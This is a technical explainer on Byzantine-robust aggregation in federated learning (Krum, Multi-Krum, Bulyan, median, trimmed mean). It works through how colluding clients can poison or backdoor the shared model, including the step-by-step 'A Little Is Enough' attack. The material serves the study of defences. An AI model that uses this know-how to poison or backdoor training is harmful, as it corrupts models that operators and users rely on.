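In the idealised calculation, a lone adversary has to be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. This is easier than it sounds when the model has many parameters. Blanchard and colleagues treat each honest update as the true gradient plus independent random noise with expected squared length V. Two honest updates differ by two independent noise terms, so the expected squared distance between them is 2V. The expected squared distance from an honest update to the true gradient is only V, because they differ by one noise term. An adversary that sends the true gradient therefore has r²/s² = 1/2, well below the threshold of 1.

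With a single parameter, an honest client may happen to send a value close to the mean and be selected by Krum. With millions of parameters and noise spread across them, this is very unlikely, because the total length of the noise is almost the same for every client. All honest updates are then about equally far from the mean, and an update at the mean is closer to each of them than they are to each other.

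Sending the exact mean would do no damage, but the adversary can add a displacement of its own. If the displacement has length D and is unrelated to the honest clients' noise, the squared distance from the adversary to an honest update is about V + D². A lone adversary still wins as long as D² is less than V. For several copies, the limit is

D² < (2T − 1) × V

where T is the threshold from the table. With ten updates and f = 3, this allows a displacement of up to 1.00, 1.22 or 1.53 times √V for one, two or three copies. The first adversary already gets most of the available room, and two accomplices extend it by about half. With 23 updates and ten copies, the limit is 3.2 times √V.

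The adversary can also put the whole displacement into a few parameters. If a model has a million parameters with equal noise, √V is a thousand times the typical noise in one parameter. The adversary could therefore shift one parameter by a thousand times its typical noise without exceeding the limit on total distance.

To do any of this, the adversary needs to know roughly where the honest mean is. Colluders can estimate it better than a lone adversary can, by training honestly on their own data and averaging the results. With identically distributed data, the expected squared error of an estimate from c clients is V/c. For a lone adversary, this error uses up all the available room, and its update does no better than an honest one on average. Two copies among ten updates would have room for a deliberate displacement of about √V, and three would have room for 1.4√V. An adversary can also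 estimate the mean from the previous round's update or, near convergence, assume that the mean is close to zero.

These results are consistent with the original proof of Krum's resilience, which requires the gradient to be much longer than the noise. For ten updates and f = 3, the gradient has to be about nine times √V, so a displacement of 1.5 times √V cannot reverse it. But gradients shrink as training converges, while the noise from sampling data remains, and Xie and colleagues point out that the assumption must eventually fail. Blanchard and colleagues prove only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with the noise, and they note that adversaries can exploit the noise there.

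### What a kept update does to the model

If Krum keeps an adversary's update, that update becomes the whole change to the model in that round. The attacker doesn't have to scale it up to outweigh honest clients, as it would if the server averaged the updates.

If Multi-Krum keeps updates from c adversaries, those updates make up c/m of the average. With ten updates and m = 7, one, two or three adversaries have a share of 14%, 29% or 43%, compared with 10%, 20% or 30% in an undefended mean. The shares are higher because Multi-Krum has discarded some honest updates that would have diluted the adversaries' updates. It compensates by limiting how far the adversaries' updates can be from the others.

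Multiplying these shares by the permitted displacement gives the adversaries' effect on the model in the idealised round. If they know the honest mean, one, two or three adversaries can shift Multi-Krum's output by 0.14, 0.35 or 0.65 times √V respectively. Under Krum, the shift equals the full displacement, which is 1.00, 1.22 or 1.53 times √V. Going from one adversary to three therefore raises the maximum shift by a factor of 4.6 under Multi-Krum and about 1.5 under Krum. The increase is larger under Multi-Krum because additional adversaries raise both their combined weight and the permitted displacement, whereas under Krum a single adversary already has full weight.

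This suggests that an operator worried about a single adversary should prefer Multi-Krum, and that its advantage shrinks as more adversaries take part in the round. Multi-Krum is also more popular than Krum, and several experimental comparisons have found it faster and more robust.

### A round in which Multi-Krum keeps every adversary

In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that single-pass Multi-Krum has bounded error. They also constructed a case in which the rule keeps all f adversaries and discards f honest clients, even though adversaries make up less than a third of the round's clients.

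With ten updates, f = 3 and one parameter, their construction looks like this. Three honest clients send −1 and four honest clients send 0. Three adversaries mirror the honest minority but stay slightly closer to the middle, at 0.99. Each score has five terms:

- An update at 0 has three neighbours at distance zero and two at squared distance 0.98, so its score is 1.96.
- An update at 0.99 has two neighbours at distance zero and three at squared distance 0.98, so its score is 2.94.
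- An update at −1 has two neighbours at distance zero and three at squared distance 1, so its score is 3.

Multi-Krum discards the three updates with the highest scores, which are the honest ones at −1. The other seven average +0.42, while the honest mean is −0.43. (Bareilles and colleagues count one more neighbour in each score than the original definition, but the outcome is the same.) The construction works whenever K is greater than 3f, because the middle group then outnumbers the adversaries, and its members have the lowest scores.

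Plain averaging would do better against these updates. The mean of all ten is almost exactly 0, which is half as far from the honest mean as Multi-Krum's output. The advantage of Multi-Krum is that the adversaries cannot increase the damage by sending 1,000 instead of 0.99, because it would then discard their updates.

The table below repeats this arrangement with fewer adversaries to show the effect of each one. In every case, there are ten updates, f is 3, three honest clients send −1, and the remaining honest clients send 0. The adversaries send the largest value that Multi-Krum still keeps.

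| Adversaries | Value they can send (just below) | Honest mean | Multi-Krum's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.33 | +0.11 |
| 2 | 0.866 | −0.38 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1.000 | −0.43 | +0.43 |

Multi-Krum discards the three clients at −1 in every row, including the one without adversaries, because their updates are the most isolated. To be kept, the adversaries' updates only need to be slightly less isolated than those of this honest minority. Adding an adversary also lets each one send a larger value, because each then has one more accomplice at distance zero. On heterogeneous data, clients with unusual data could form such a minority without any attacker arranging it, but the adversaries would need to know roughly where those clients' updates lay.

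The proof of a bounded error holds even if Multi-Krum keeps as many adversarial updates as it can. It bounds their effect in two steps. First, the m kept updates have the lowest scores, so their average score cannot exceed the honest updates' average, which depends only on how much the honest updates vary. Second, the K − f updates nearest to any update, counting the update itself, include at least K − 2f honest ones. An adversary with a low score must therefore be close to at least that many honest clients and cannot be arbitrarily far from their mean. The bound weakens as f approaches half of K, because K − 2f approaches zero.

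The upper bound that Bareilles and colleagues prove is constant for small m, then falls to its lowest value at m = K − f. This agrees with the experiments that favour Multi-Krum over Krum. But a smaller upper bound does not mean that the rule does better in every round. In their construction, m = 4 would keep only the four honest updates at 0.

### Early attacks on Krum

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested a single adversary. Ten clients took part in every round and held identically distributed pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The adversary wanted the global model to classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It alternated between training for this goal and making its update look normal, which it did by training on ordinary data and keeping its update close to the average honest update from the previous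 round. Krum kept the adversary's update in 26 of 40 rounds, whereas choosing a client at random would have kept it in about four.

This matches the argument that, in high dimensions, a lone adversary can often get its update selected if it has a good estimate of where the honest updates will be. The attacker also needed much less scaling than in the attack on plain averaging with ten clients, multiplying the malicious part of its update by 2 rather than 10. The global model still reached good accuracy, so the attack was not obvious from ordinary tests. However, the attack aimed only to get a single chosen picture misclassified, which is a more modest goal than planting a backdoor.

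Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum with 1,000 participants in one round of training a next-word predictor. They found that an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of the participants was very likely to have its model kept. The honest updates were widely scattered. The attacker trained a backdoored model that stayed close to the current global model and submitted it for every participant it controlled. Near convergence, updates are densest around the global model, so the backdoored model had many near neighbours.

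Collusion probably contributed little to this result. The attacker's position near the centre matters far more than having nine neighbours at distance zero. If ten of 1,000 updates are identical and f = 10, the idealised threshold is 1.009, compared with 1 for a lone adversary.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider Multi-Krum similarly vulnerable, because the attacker can scale up its update to offset the averaging while trying to stay close to the global model. This is plausible if m is small. With m = 990, however, ten adversaries have a combined weight of about 1%, so each would have to send 99 times the change it wants. This multiplies the change's squared length by nearly 10,000, so Multi-Krum could keep the update only if the intended change were very small. The claim that a tiny fraction of adversaries is enough therefore holds much more clearly for Krum than for Multi-Krum with the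 usual choice of m.

### Heterogeneous data and Bulyan

Heterogeneous data make s² in the idealised calculation large, so adversaries' updates can be farther from the honest ones and still be selected. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) argue in *SparseFed* that this makes distance-based defences unsuitable for large federated systems. In their colluding attack, all adversaries in a round send the same update, so the distance between the copies is zero while the honest updates are widely scattered.

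The simulation had 100,000 devices, each with images from only one class, and sampled 100 per round. Two percent of the devices were adversaries, so each round included two on average. With two copies among 100 updates and f = 2, the idealised threshold is only 1.01. The zero distance between the two copies, emphasised in the argument, would therefore make little difference to Krum in a typical round, and the wide spread of the honest updates is the more important part of the explanation.

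Even without an attack, Krum reduced accuracy in this setting to 10%, compared with 90% without a defence. This is no better than guessing among ten classes. Panda and colleagues attribute the drop to Krum's choice of a single update, which makes the global model overfit to one device's small dataset, here containing only one class. An operator of such a system would have to reject Krum regardless of how many adversaries it can tolerate.

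They also tested Bulyan, a rule that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). It is designed for updates whose total distance from the others is ordinary but which have extreme values in a few parameters. Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a subset of the updates. Then, for each parameter separately, it averages only the values in that subset that are closest to their median. If an update with one extreme value passes the first step, the second will usually exclude that value.

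Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 updates to tolerate f adversaries, compared with 2f + 3 for Krum. With ten sampled clients, it can tolerate only one adversary, and tolerating three requires at least 15 clients. If Bulyan uses Krum in its first step, that step still relies on distances, so colluding copies can enter the subset as described above. The second step may not remove their changes if they alter many parameters slightly instead of a few drastically. Xie and colleagues suggest that Bulyan may share Krum's flaws, though they did not test it.

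In experiments by Panda and colleagues, adversaries tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images. Against Bulyan combined with a limit on the length of each update, they succeeded for 36% of these images on CIFAR-10, 82% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 100% on Fashion-MNIST. With the length limit alone, they succeeded for 100% on all three. Bulyan therefore helped on two datasets but did not reliably exclude an average of two adversaries in 100.

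Some of these failures may be due to chance in the sampling. If f was 2, as in one of the tests without attackers, about a third of the rounds would have had more adversaries than Bulyan was set to tolerate. A higher f would let Bulyan tolerate the number of adversaries in more of those rounds, but it also lowers accuracy, because Bulyan discards the equivalent of 4f + 2 updates. Without any attack, accuracy was 80% with f = 2 and 24% with f = 10.

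## How far colluding adversaries can move a median

Unlike Krum and Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median does not keep or discard whole updates. Every client, adversary or not, has one vote on every parameter, and the damage depends on how far the adversaries' votes move the middle of the sorted values. (If K is even, the median is the mean of the middle two.)

Xie and colleagues give an example with five clients and one parameter. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two adversaries send −4 and −2. The sorted list is −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, so the median is −0.1. The honest mean is +0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Sending −4,000 and −2,000 would have the same effect, because only the order of the values matters.

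If only the first adversary had taken part, the middle values would have been −0.1 and 0.1, and the median 0. Each adversary moves the median by half a place in the sorted list of honest values. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as most of the values are honest. In this example, two adversaries have already pushed it to the edge of that range. A third would make the median the average of −0.1 and an adversary's value, which could be anything.

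The adversaries have to agree on a direction for each parameter. If one had sent −4 and the other +4, the two values would have cancelled out and the median would have stayed at 0.1. When adversaries choose directions independently, the typical imbalance between the two directions grows only with the square root of the number of adversaries.

### From the share of adversaries to the shift

Let e be the share of adversaries in a round, and suppose that they all send values above every honest one. Half of the K values lie below the median, and all of these come from honest clients. Since there are K(1 − e) honest clients, the share of honest values below the median is

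(K/2) / (K(1 − e)) = 1 / (2(1 − e))

With 20% adversaries, the median is the value that 62.5% of honest clients fall below, instead of 50%. Its distance from the honest centre depends on how the honest values are spread. If they follow a normal distribution and the round has many clients, the shifts are as follows.

| Adversaries in the round | Share of honest values below the median | Shift in honest standard deviations |
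|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.6% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 71.4% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 0.97 |
| 45% | 90.9% | 1.34 |

Adversaries making up 10% of clients shift the median by 0.14 standard deviations. Going from 30% to 40% adds 0.40, and going from 40% to 45% adds almost as much. Honest values are dense near the centre and sparse in the tails, so each further place the median moves along the sorted list is a larger step. But at 49% the shift is still only about 2.1 standard deviations, because a normal distribution has few extreme values. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives general bounds that follow the same pattern. Up to an adversarial share of one fifth, the error beyond ordinary sampling noise is at most proportional to the share. Above that, the bound grows with the square root of a logarithm that becomes infinite at one half.

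Other rules would not do better than the median in the worst case, at least for a single parameter. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Peter Huber with showing in 1964 that the median has the smallest maximum bias of all equivariant estimators of location, which are those that move by the same amount as the data when all the data move together. Some shift is therefore unavoidable when the server has only one list of values to go by.

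### The trimmed mean

With the trimmed mean, the server drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. If colluding adversaries submit the highest values, these make up some or all of the f values dropped at the top, so more of the highest honest values stay in. The f values dropped at the bottom are all honest. The average therefore rises, even though it may include no adversarial values.

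The table gives the largest expected shift under each rule for ten sampled clients, assuming the honest values are normally distributed. Shifts are again measured in standard deviations of the honest values. The trimmed mean uses f = 3, so it averages the middle four values.

| Adversaries in the round | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
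| 4 | 0.95 | No limit |

With f = 3, a fourth adversary exceeds the trimmed mean's tolerance, and the average then includes one adversarial value of any size. The median has no f to set and tolerates adversaries until they supply half the values. A smaller f also lets a single adversary shift the trimmed mean further, by 0.19 with f = 1 compared with 0.14 with f = 3. However, the server averages more values when f is small, which gives a more accurate result when nobody attacks.

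If the adversaries shift every parameter, the total displacement under the median is 0.14, 0.31 or 0.56 times √V for one, two or three adversaries, where √V is the typical distance of an honest update from the honest mean. The idealised limits for Multi-Krum were similar, at 0.14, 0.35 and 0.65 times √V, but there the adversaries can concentrate the whole displacement in a few parameters, while the median limits the shift of each parameter separately. However, adversaries facing a median do not need to know where the honest updates are, and only need to choose a direction and send a large update.

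### Why a fraction of a standard deviation matters

A shift of 0.31 standard deviations is smaller than the ordinary noise in a round, since the median of ten honest values varies from round to round by about 0.37. But the shift is always in the same direction, so it accumulates faster than the noise, which partly cancels out. Over 100 rounds with two adversaries in each, the shift adds up to 31 standard deviations and the noise to about 3.7.

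With random sampling, most rounds in a small system have no adversary or only one. In the 50-client system, the expected shifts in the median over 300 rounds add up to about 8 standard deviations with one adversary, 17 with two and 26 with three. The total is almost proportional to the number of adversaries, b, because two are rarely sampled in the same round, and when they are, the second adds only slightly more than the first.

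In real training, honest updates move a shifted parameter back towards its best value, so it settles where the honest gradient balances the shift. For a loss with curvature μ in one parameter, a constant shift of z standard deviations leaves an excess loss of z²σ²/(2μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest gradients. Raising the adversaries' share from 10% to 30% multiplies z by four and the excess loss by about 16. The same happens in each of the model's parameters, of which there may be millions.

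Xie and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where honest clients have a majority of one. The median is then the most extreme honest value on the adversaries' side, and its expected value is at least σ/√(h − 1) away from the true gradient, where h is the number of honest clients. As training converges, the gradient must eventually become smaller than that distance, and the median then points in the wrong direction on average. The bound is conservative. With 13 honest clients and 12 adversaries, as in their experiment with the median, the bound is 0.29σ, but the expected shift for normally distributed values is about 1.67σ.

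The problem affects every rule that treats each round separately, including Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that for any such rule there are training problems on which the error never falls below a floor proportional to eσ²/μ, even with identically distributed data and unlimited rounds. Adversaries can hide a small push within the noise of any single round, and a server that keeps no record of earlier rounds cannot tell that the push always comes from the same clients.

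### "A Little Is Enough"

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) designed an attack that uses small shifts. They considered workers with identically distributed data who all take part in every round, so the three counts of adversaries are equal. Earlier attacks had sent values far from the honest mean, but they looked for the largest change that a defence would not remove.

Suppose that 24 of 50 workers are adversaries. A majority is 26, so they are two short. However, some honest values always lie far from the mean by chance. If two honest values are farther out than the adversaries' common value, then those two and the 24 adversaries form a majority on that side, and the median is the adversaries' value. In general, n workers with b adversaries require

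s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − b

honest supporters, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each additional adversary reduces s by one. With fewer supporters to find, the adversaries can move farther into the tail, where honest values are rarer.

The attack has three steps:

1. Estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, using the adversaries' own data if necessary.
2. Find the largest z for which s honest values probably lie more than z standard deviations above the mean.
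3. Have every adversary send μ + zσ for every parameter.

For 24 adversaries among 50 workers, Baruch and colleagues calculate (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96. In a normal distribution, 96% of values lie below the point 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so they set z = 1.75.

This calculation mistakenly draws the two supporters from all 50 workers, when they can only come from the 26 honest ones. On average, only about one of 26 honest values lies beyond 1.75 standard deviations, and the chance that at least two do is 28%. Dividing by the number of honest workers instead gives (26 − 2)/26 = 0.923 and z = 1.43. It seems the mistake was corrected before publication. On NeurIPS's review page for *A Little Is Enough* (2019), a reviewer who objects to the notation restates the condition with n − b in the denominator. Even with the correction, the chance of finding two supporters for a given parameter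 is only about 60%.

The mistake matters more when there are fewer adversaries, as the figures for 50 workers show.

| Adversaries | Supporters needed | z, dividing by all workers | z, dividing by honest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 |

An attacker facing only the median does not need to keep the malicious values moderate. If the 24 adversaries sent enormous values, the median would be the average of the two highest honest values, about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. But moderate values also get past rules that discard outliers, so the attacker does not need to know which defence the server uses.

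Small groups of adversaries would find the first step difficult. Three adversaries who know only their own data can estimate the mean of each parameter to within about 0.58 standard deviations. In a round of ten clients, the corrected formula gives them a z of only 0.18, so in any one round the estimation error would be much larger than the intended shift. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the paper did not state whether the adversaries in the experiments knew the honest workers' data.

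### What the 2019 experiments found

Baruch and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with 51 workers. To measure the damage from a shift alone, they first had all 51 workers shift every parameter, with no defence. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of half a standard deviation and to 20.9% with a full one. On MNIST, the same shifts reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%.

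In the next experiment, 20% of the workers were adversaries, each shifting its CIFAR-10 parameters by one standard deviation. Relative to its level without an attack, accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. When only 5% of the workers (two or three) were adversaries, accuracy with Krum still fell by 33%. On MNIST, with 24% adversaries and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the methods ranked in the same order, from plain averaging as the best to Krum as the worst.

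Averaging did well because it diluted the attack. When 20% of workers are adversaries and each shifts its update by one standard deviation, the mean moves by only 0.2 standard deviations. Krum can pass on the whole shift if it keeps an adversary's update. Its loss of 66% is almost the same as the loss when all workers shifted by one standard deviation. However, averaging offers no protection against a single huge value.

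The shifts in these tests were larger than the attack's formula allows. For 12 adversaries among 51 workers, the corrected formula gives z = 0.36, and the original gives 0.60. So the adversaries did not control the median, and the trimmed mean failed for a different reason. Baruch and colleagues describe three variants of the trimmed mean and tested the one used in Bulyan, which averages the n − 2b values closest to the median. With ten adversaries, it keeps 31 of 51 values. If honest values follow a normal distribution, only about 20 of them are closer to the median than the adversarial values are, so the rule keeps all ten adversarial values and its result shifts by about 0.5 standard deviations. The ordinary trimmed mean, which drops equal numbers of values from the top and bottom, would shift by about 0.3, much like the median. Baruch and colleagues say their attack works similarly on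 all the variants, but this calculation suggests the one they tested is more vulnerable.

Planting a backdoor required much smaller changes, which did stay within the formula's range. Twelve adversaries used z = 0.2 to train the model to assign any image with a bright square in the corner to one class. Backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81% with the trimmed mean, 84% with Bulyan and 95% with Krum, but only 7% with plain averaging. Accuracy on clean images fell from 59.6% to between 52% and 56% under the three defences. On MNIST, the defended models learned the backdoor almost perfectly and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

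Baruch and colleagues did not test the coordinate-wise median, and their CIFAR-10 network was weak even for 2019. The published version of *A little is enough* (2019) added CIFAR-100 and reported that collusion by fewer than 25% of workers could halve accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues later ran the same attack on CIFAR-10, and accuracy dropped significantly with every robust rule they tried that did not use information from earlier rounds.

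### What the median costs when nobody attacks

A median can also be far from the mean without any adversaries. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The difference is 0.28 standard deviations, and sampling more clients does not reduce it. If the values were normally distributed, colluding adversaries would have to make up 18% of clients to move the median that far.

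Heterogeneous data make such differences common. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their next-word predictor without attackers, its test accuracy was 16.2% with median-based aggregation and 19.3% with averaging. They explain that median-based rules limit updates that go against the majority. This could happen through the model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, which make up 94% of its parameters. A client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data. If fewer than half of the sampled clients have used a word, more than half of the changes submitted for its embedding are zero, and so is the median. The embedding then stays the same in that round, even if every client that used the word agrees on how to change it.

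Even without adversaries, the median can lose much more accuracy when clients' data differ. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), 20 clients, none of them adversaries, trained on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. When clients had similar data, the median reached 97.7% accuracy, about one percentage point below averaging. When their data differed, averaging still reached 98.8%, but the median fell to 80.4% because the model learned only the most common digits.

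Colluding adversaries can move the median without sending unusual values. In the paper's "mimic" attack, they all copy one honest client's update, so the median counts that update several times. No filter could identify the copies as malicious from their values, because an honest client sent the same values. With five adversaries among 25 clients, the median reached 90.8% accuracy when the clients' data was similar but only 64.3% when it was heterogeneous, where plain averaging reached 92.7%.

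### Momentum, bucketing and mixing

Every shift in the tables is a multiple of the honest standard deviation, so one remedy is to make honest updates more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues do this with worker momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the standard deviation of the noise falls to √(0.1/1.9), or about 23%, of its original value, and the adversaries' possible shift falls by the same factor. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training then converges with any aggregation rule that meets their definition of robustness.

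The proof assumes that the same clients are adversaries throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) simulates three workers and changes which one is the adversary during training. With worker momentum, the model drifted towards poor solutions, and a stronger attack moved it farther. After an adversary becomes honest, its running average still includes its recent attack.

Sampling can also make a client's running average out of date. In the 50-client system, a client takes part in one round in five on average, so the oldest of its last ten gradients comes from about 50 rounds ago, when the model may have been quite different. Momentum doesn't help with heterogeneity either, because a client with unusual data also has an unusual running average.

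Bucketing, from the paper of that name, is meant for heterogeneous data. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in groups of s, and applies the median or another rule to the group averages. Averaging divides the variance among honest values by s. However, one adversary corrupts its group's average, so the share of corrupted inputs to the rule can be up to s times as large.

This increase is dangerous in small rounds. If ten clients are grouped in pairs, the median has five inputs. Three adversaries land in three different pairs with probability 2/3, and they then control a majority of the inputs and can move the median as far as they like. The plain median would limit their expected shift to 0.56 standard deviations. Even a lone adversary gains if the honest data are all alike, because its largest expected shift rises from 0.14 to 0.21 standard deviations. Bucketing is worthwhile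 when the median's error on heterogeneous data is a larger problem than the adversaries and the server samples enough clients to keep an honest majority after some of it is lost to bucketing.

In nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), the server replaces each update with the average of the K − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then takes the median. The method uses no random groups. Suppose that six honest clients send 0, three send 1 and one adversary sends 100. The honest mean is 0.33, but the plain median is 0, the same as if the three clients at 1 had also sent 0. With f = 1, mixing replaces each honest value with the average of all nine honest values, 0.33, and the adversary's value with about 11.4. The median is then 0.33, equal to the honest mean.

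Mixing can make the median less accurate. In the arrangement that defeated Multi-Krum, three honest clients send −1, four send 0 and three adversaries send 0.99. The plain median is 0, and the honest mean is −0.43. With f = 3, mixing replaces each 0 and each 0.99 with the average of those seven values, +0.42, which becomes the median. This roughly doubles the median's distance from the honest mean, from 0.43 to 0.85.

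## How guarantees weaken as adversaries approach one half

The attacks described so far give only a lower bound on the damage adversaries can do, since a cleverer attack might shift the same rule's output farther. A proven guarantee bounds the error that any attack can cause, provided the number of adversaries meets a certain condition.

An aggregation rule's guarantee depends on its *breakdown point*, the fraction of adversarial inputs at which adversaries can move the output without limit. The median's breakdown point is one half, and the operator sets the trimmed mean's by choosing how many extreme values to discard. Below the breakdown point, the error is bounded but can still be large. With 40% adversaries, for example, the median can be off by almost one standard deviation of the honest updates in every parameter.

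### Why no rule can tolerate half

When half of the clients are adversaries, no rule that looks only at the updates can guarantee a bounded error. Suppose that five of ten clients send 0 and the other five send 1. Either group could be the honest one, and the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer in both. In at least one case, that answer is at least 0.5 away from the value on which all honest clients agree. If the second group sends 1,000 instead of 1, the error is at least 500, and it can grow without limit as the values move further apart. *Fixing by Mixing* proves the impossibility using the example with zeros and ones.

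When half the clients are adversaries, watching them for longer doesn't help the server identify the honest half, because the adversaries can keep behaving exactly as honest clients with their data would. The server needs information from another source, such as its own test data.

The result concerns the worst case, so a rule may still survive a particular attack by half of the clients. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), two of four clients each multiplied their honest update by −10, without coordinating what they sent. Half of the standard robust rules in the comparison failed.

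### The robustness coefficient

Below the breakdown point, the usual measure of a rule's error is its *robustness coefficient*, written κ:

κ = the largest possible value of ‖R − ū‖² / V

The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's output, R, and its target, the mean of the honest updates, ū. V is the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. The maximum is over all possible updates and every choice of K − f clients as the honest ones, because it isn't known which clients are honest. If κ is 4, the output can be up to twice as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update is.

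Bareilles and colleagues introduced this definition. *Fixing by Mixing* had called a rule robust with coefficient κ if the ratio never exceeds κ, so one rule could have many coefficients, some needlessly large.

Dividing by V makes the measure a fair test of the rules, since adversaries can hide only where honest clients disagree. It also means that when all honest updates are identical, and V is therefore zero, a rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly their common value.

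This requirement leads to a lower bound for every rule. Suppose that f = 3 and that seven of ten clients send 0 and three send 1. The seven could be the honest clients, in which case they all agree, so the rule has to return 0. But the adversaries could also be three of the clients that sent 0. The honest clients would then be four that sent 0 and three that sent 1, with a mean of 0.43 and a variance of 0.245. The squared error is 0.184, and dividing it by the variance gives 0.75. For any K and f, the same argument gives

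κ ≥ f / (K − 2f)

which grows without limit as f approaches half of K.

The ratio can become this large even when the adversaries move the output only a little. With 100 clients and f = 49, suppose 51 send 0 and 49 send 1. The rule again has to return 0, although the honest clients could be the 49 that sent 1 and two of the 51 that sent 0. The error is less than 1, but almost all the honest clients agree, so their variance is tiny and the ratio is 24.5. Near one half, adversaries can therefore overrule a nearly unanimous group of honest clients.

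Guarantees weaken less sharply near one half under other measures. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) divides the error by the largest distance between any two honest updates. The lower bound for every rule is then f/(K − f), which is 0.11 for 10% adversaries and 0.67 for 40%, and stays below 1 as long as adversaries make up less than half of the clients. In the example with 49 adversaries, two honest updates are still 1 apart, however few clients sent 0.

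The choice of measure matters even more for the median. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses unsquared distances, and its bound for the coordinate-wise median includes a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, this factor is 1,000. It disappears with squared distances because both the squared error and the variance are sums over the parameters. Coefficients from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers define them the same way.

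### Bounds for 100 clients

Bareilles and colleagues prove that Krum's coefficient is at most

(√2 + 1)² × (K − f)/(K − 2f)

where (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83. For Multi-Krum with m = K − f, they prove an upper bound of

(K − f)/(K − 2f) × ( √((K − 2f)/(K − f)) + √(2f/(K − f)) + f/(K − f) )²

or Krum's bound, if that is smaller. (Their main theorem prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof shows that it is an upper bound.) These results hold for their version of Krum and any f below half of K.

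*Fixing by Mixing* proves an upper bound of 4 × ((K − f)/(K − 2f))² for the coordinate-wise median and 6f(K − f)/(K − 2f)² for the trimmed mean. With 100 clients in a round, the formulas give the following values.

| Tolerated adversaries f | Lower bound for any rule | Krum, at most | Multi-Krum, at most | Median, at most | Trimmed mean, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
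| 20 | 0.33 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 2 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 36 | 36 |

The coefficients refer to squared distances. Multi-Krum's output is at most 1.6√V from the honest mean when f is 10, and at most 4.2√V when f is 40.

Krum's bound is 2.5 times Multi-Krum's at f = 10, but only about 1% larger at f = 40, and the two are equal from f = 41. Multi-Krum does better because it averages updates, which dilutes the adversarial ones. In the proof's worst case, all f adversarial updates are among the K − f that the rule keeps. They make up 10 of the 90 kept updates (11%) at f = 10, but 40 of 60 (67%) at f = 40, where averaging offers little protection.

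A smaller upper bound doesn't prove that a rule is better, because the true coefficient may be far below it. Bareilles and colleagues also give lower bounds for both rules. When K is greater than 3f, the lower bound for Multi-Krum is 4f/(K − 2f), which is four times the lower bound that applies to any rule. It comes from the arrangement in which Multi-Krum keeps every adversary. At f = 10, Krum's true coefficient is between 1.2 and 6.6, and Multi-Krum's is between 0.5 and 2.6. At f = 30, Krum's is between 2.3 and 10.2, and Multi-Krum's is between 3.0 and 7.8. The ranges overlap in both cases, so Krum could in theory have the smaller coefficient.

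Krum's lower bound comes from an example that also applies to the median. Of 90 honest clients, 49 send 1 and 41 send 0, and ten adversaries also send 0. Krum and the median both return 0, because the adversaries make 0 the majority value. The honest mean is 0.54, and the ratio is 1.2. The trimmed mean's coefficient at f = 10 is at most 0.84, so its worst-case error must be lower than that of either rule. At f = 20, its upper bound is 2.7 and the lower bound for the other two is 1.6, so these bounds no longer show which rule has the lowest worst-case error.

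The minimum gradient length in Krum's original proof also rises with f. With 100 clients, Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives minimums of 21, 36, 59 and 104 times √V for f = 10, 20, 30 and 40. They suggest meeting the requirement by using larger mini-batches (the random data samples clients use to compute gradients) to reduce noise. Because noise falls with the square root of the batch size, going from f = 10 to f = 40 would require batches about 25 times as large.

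### Bounds and measured accuracy

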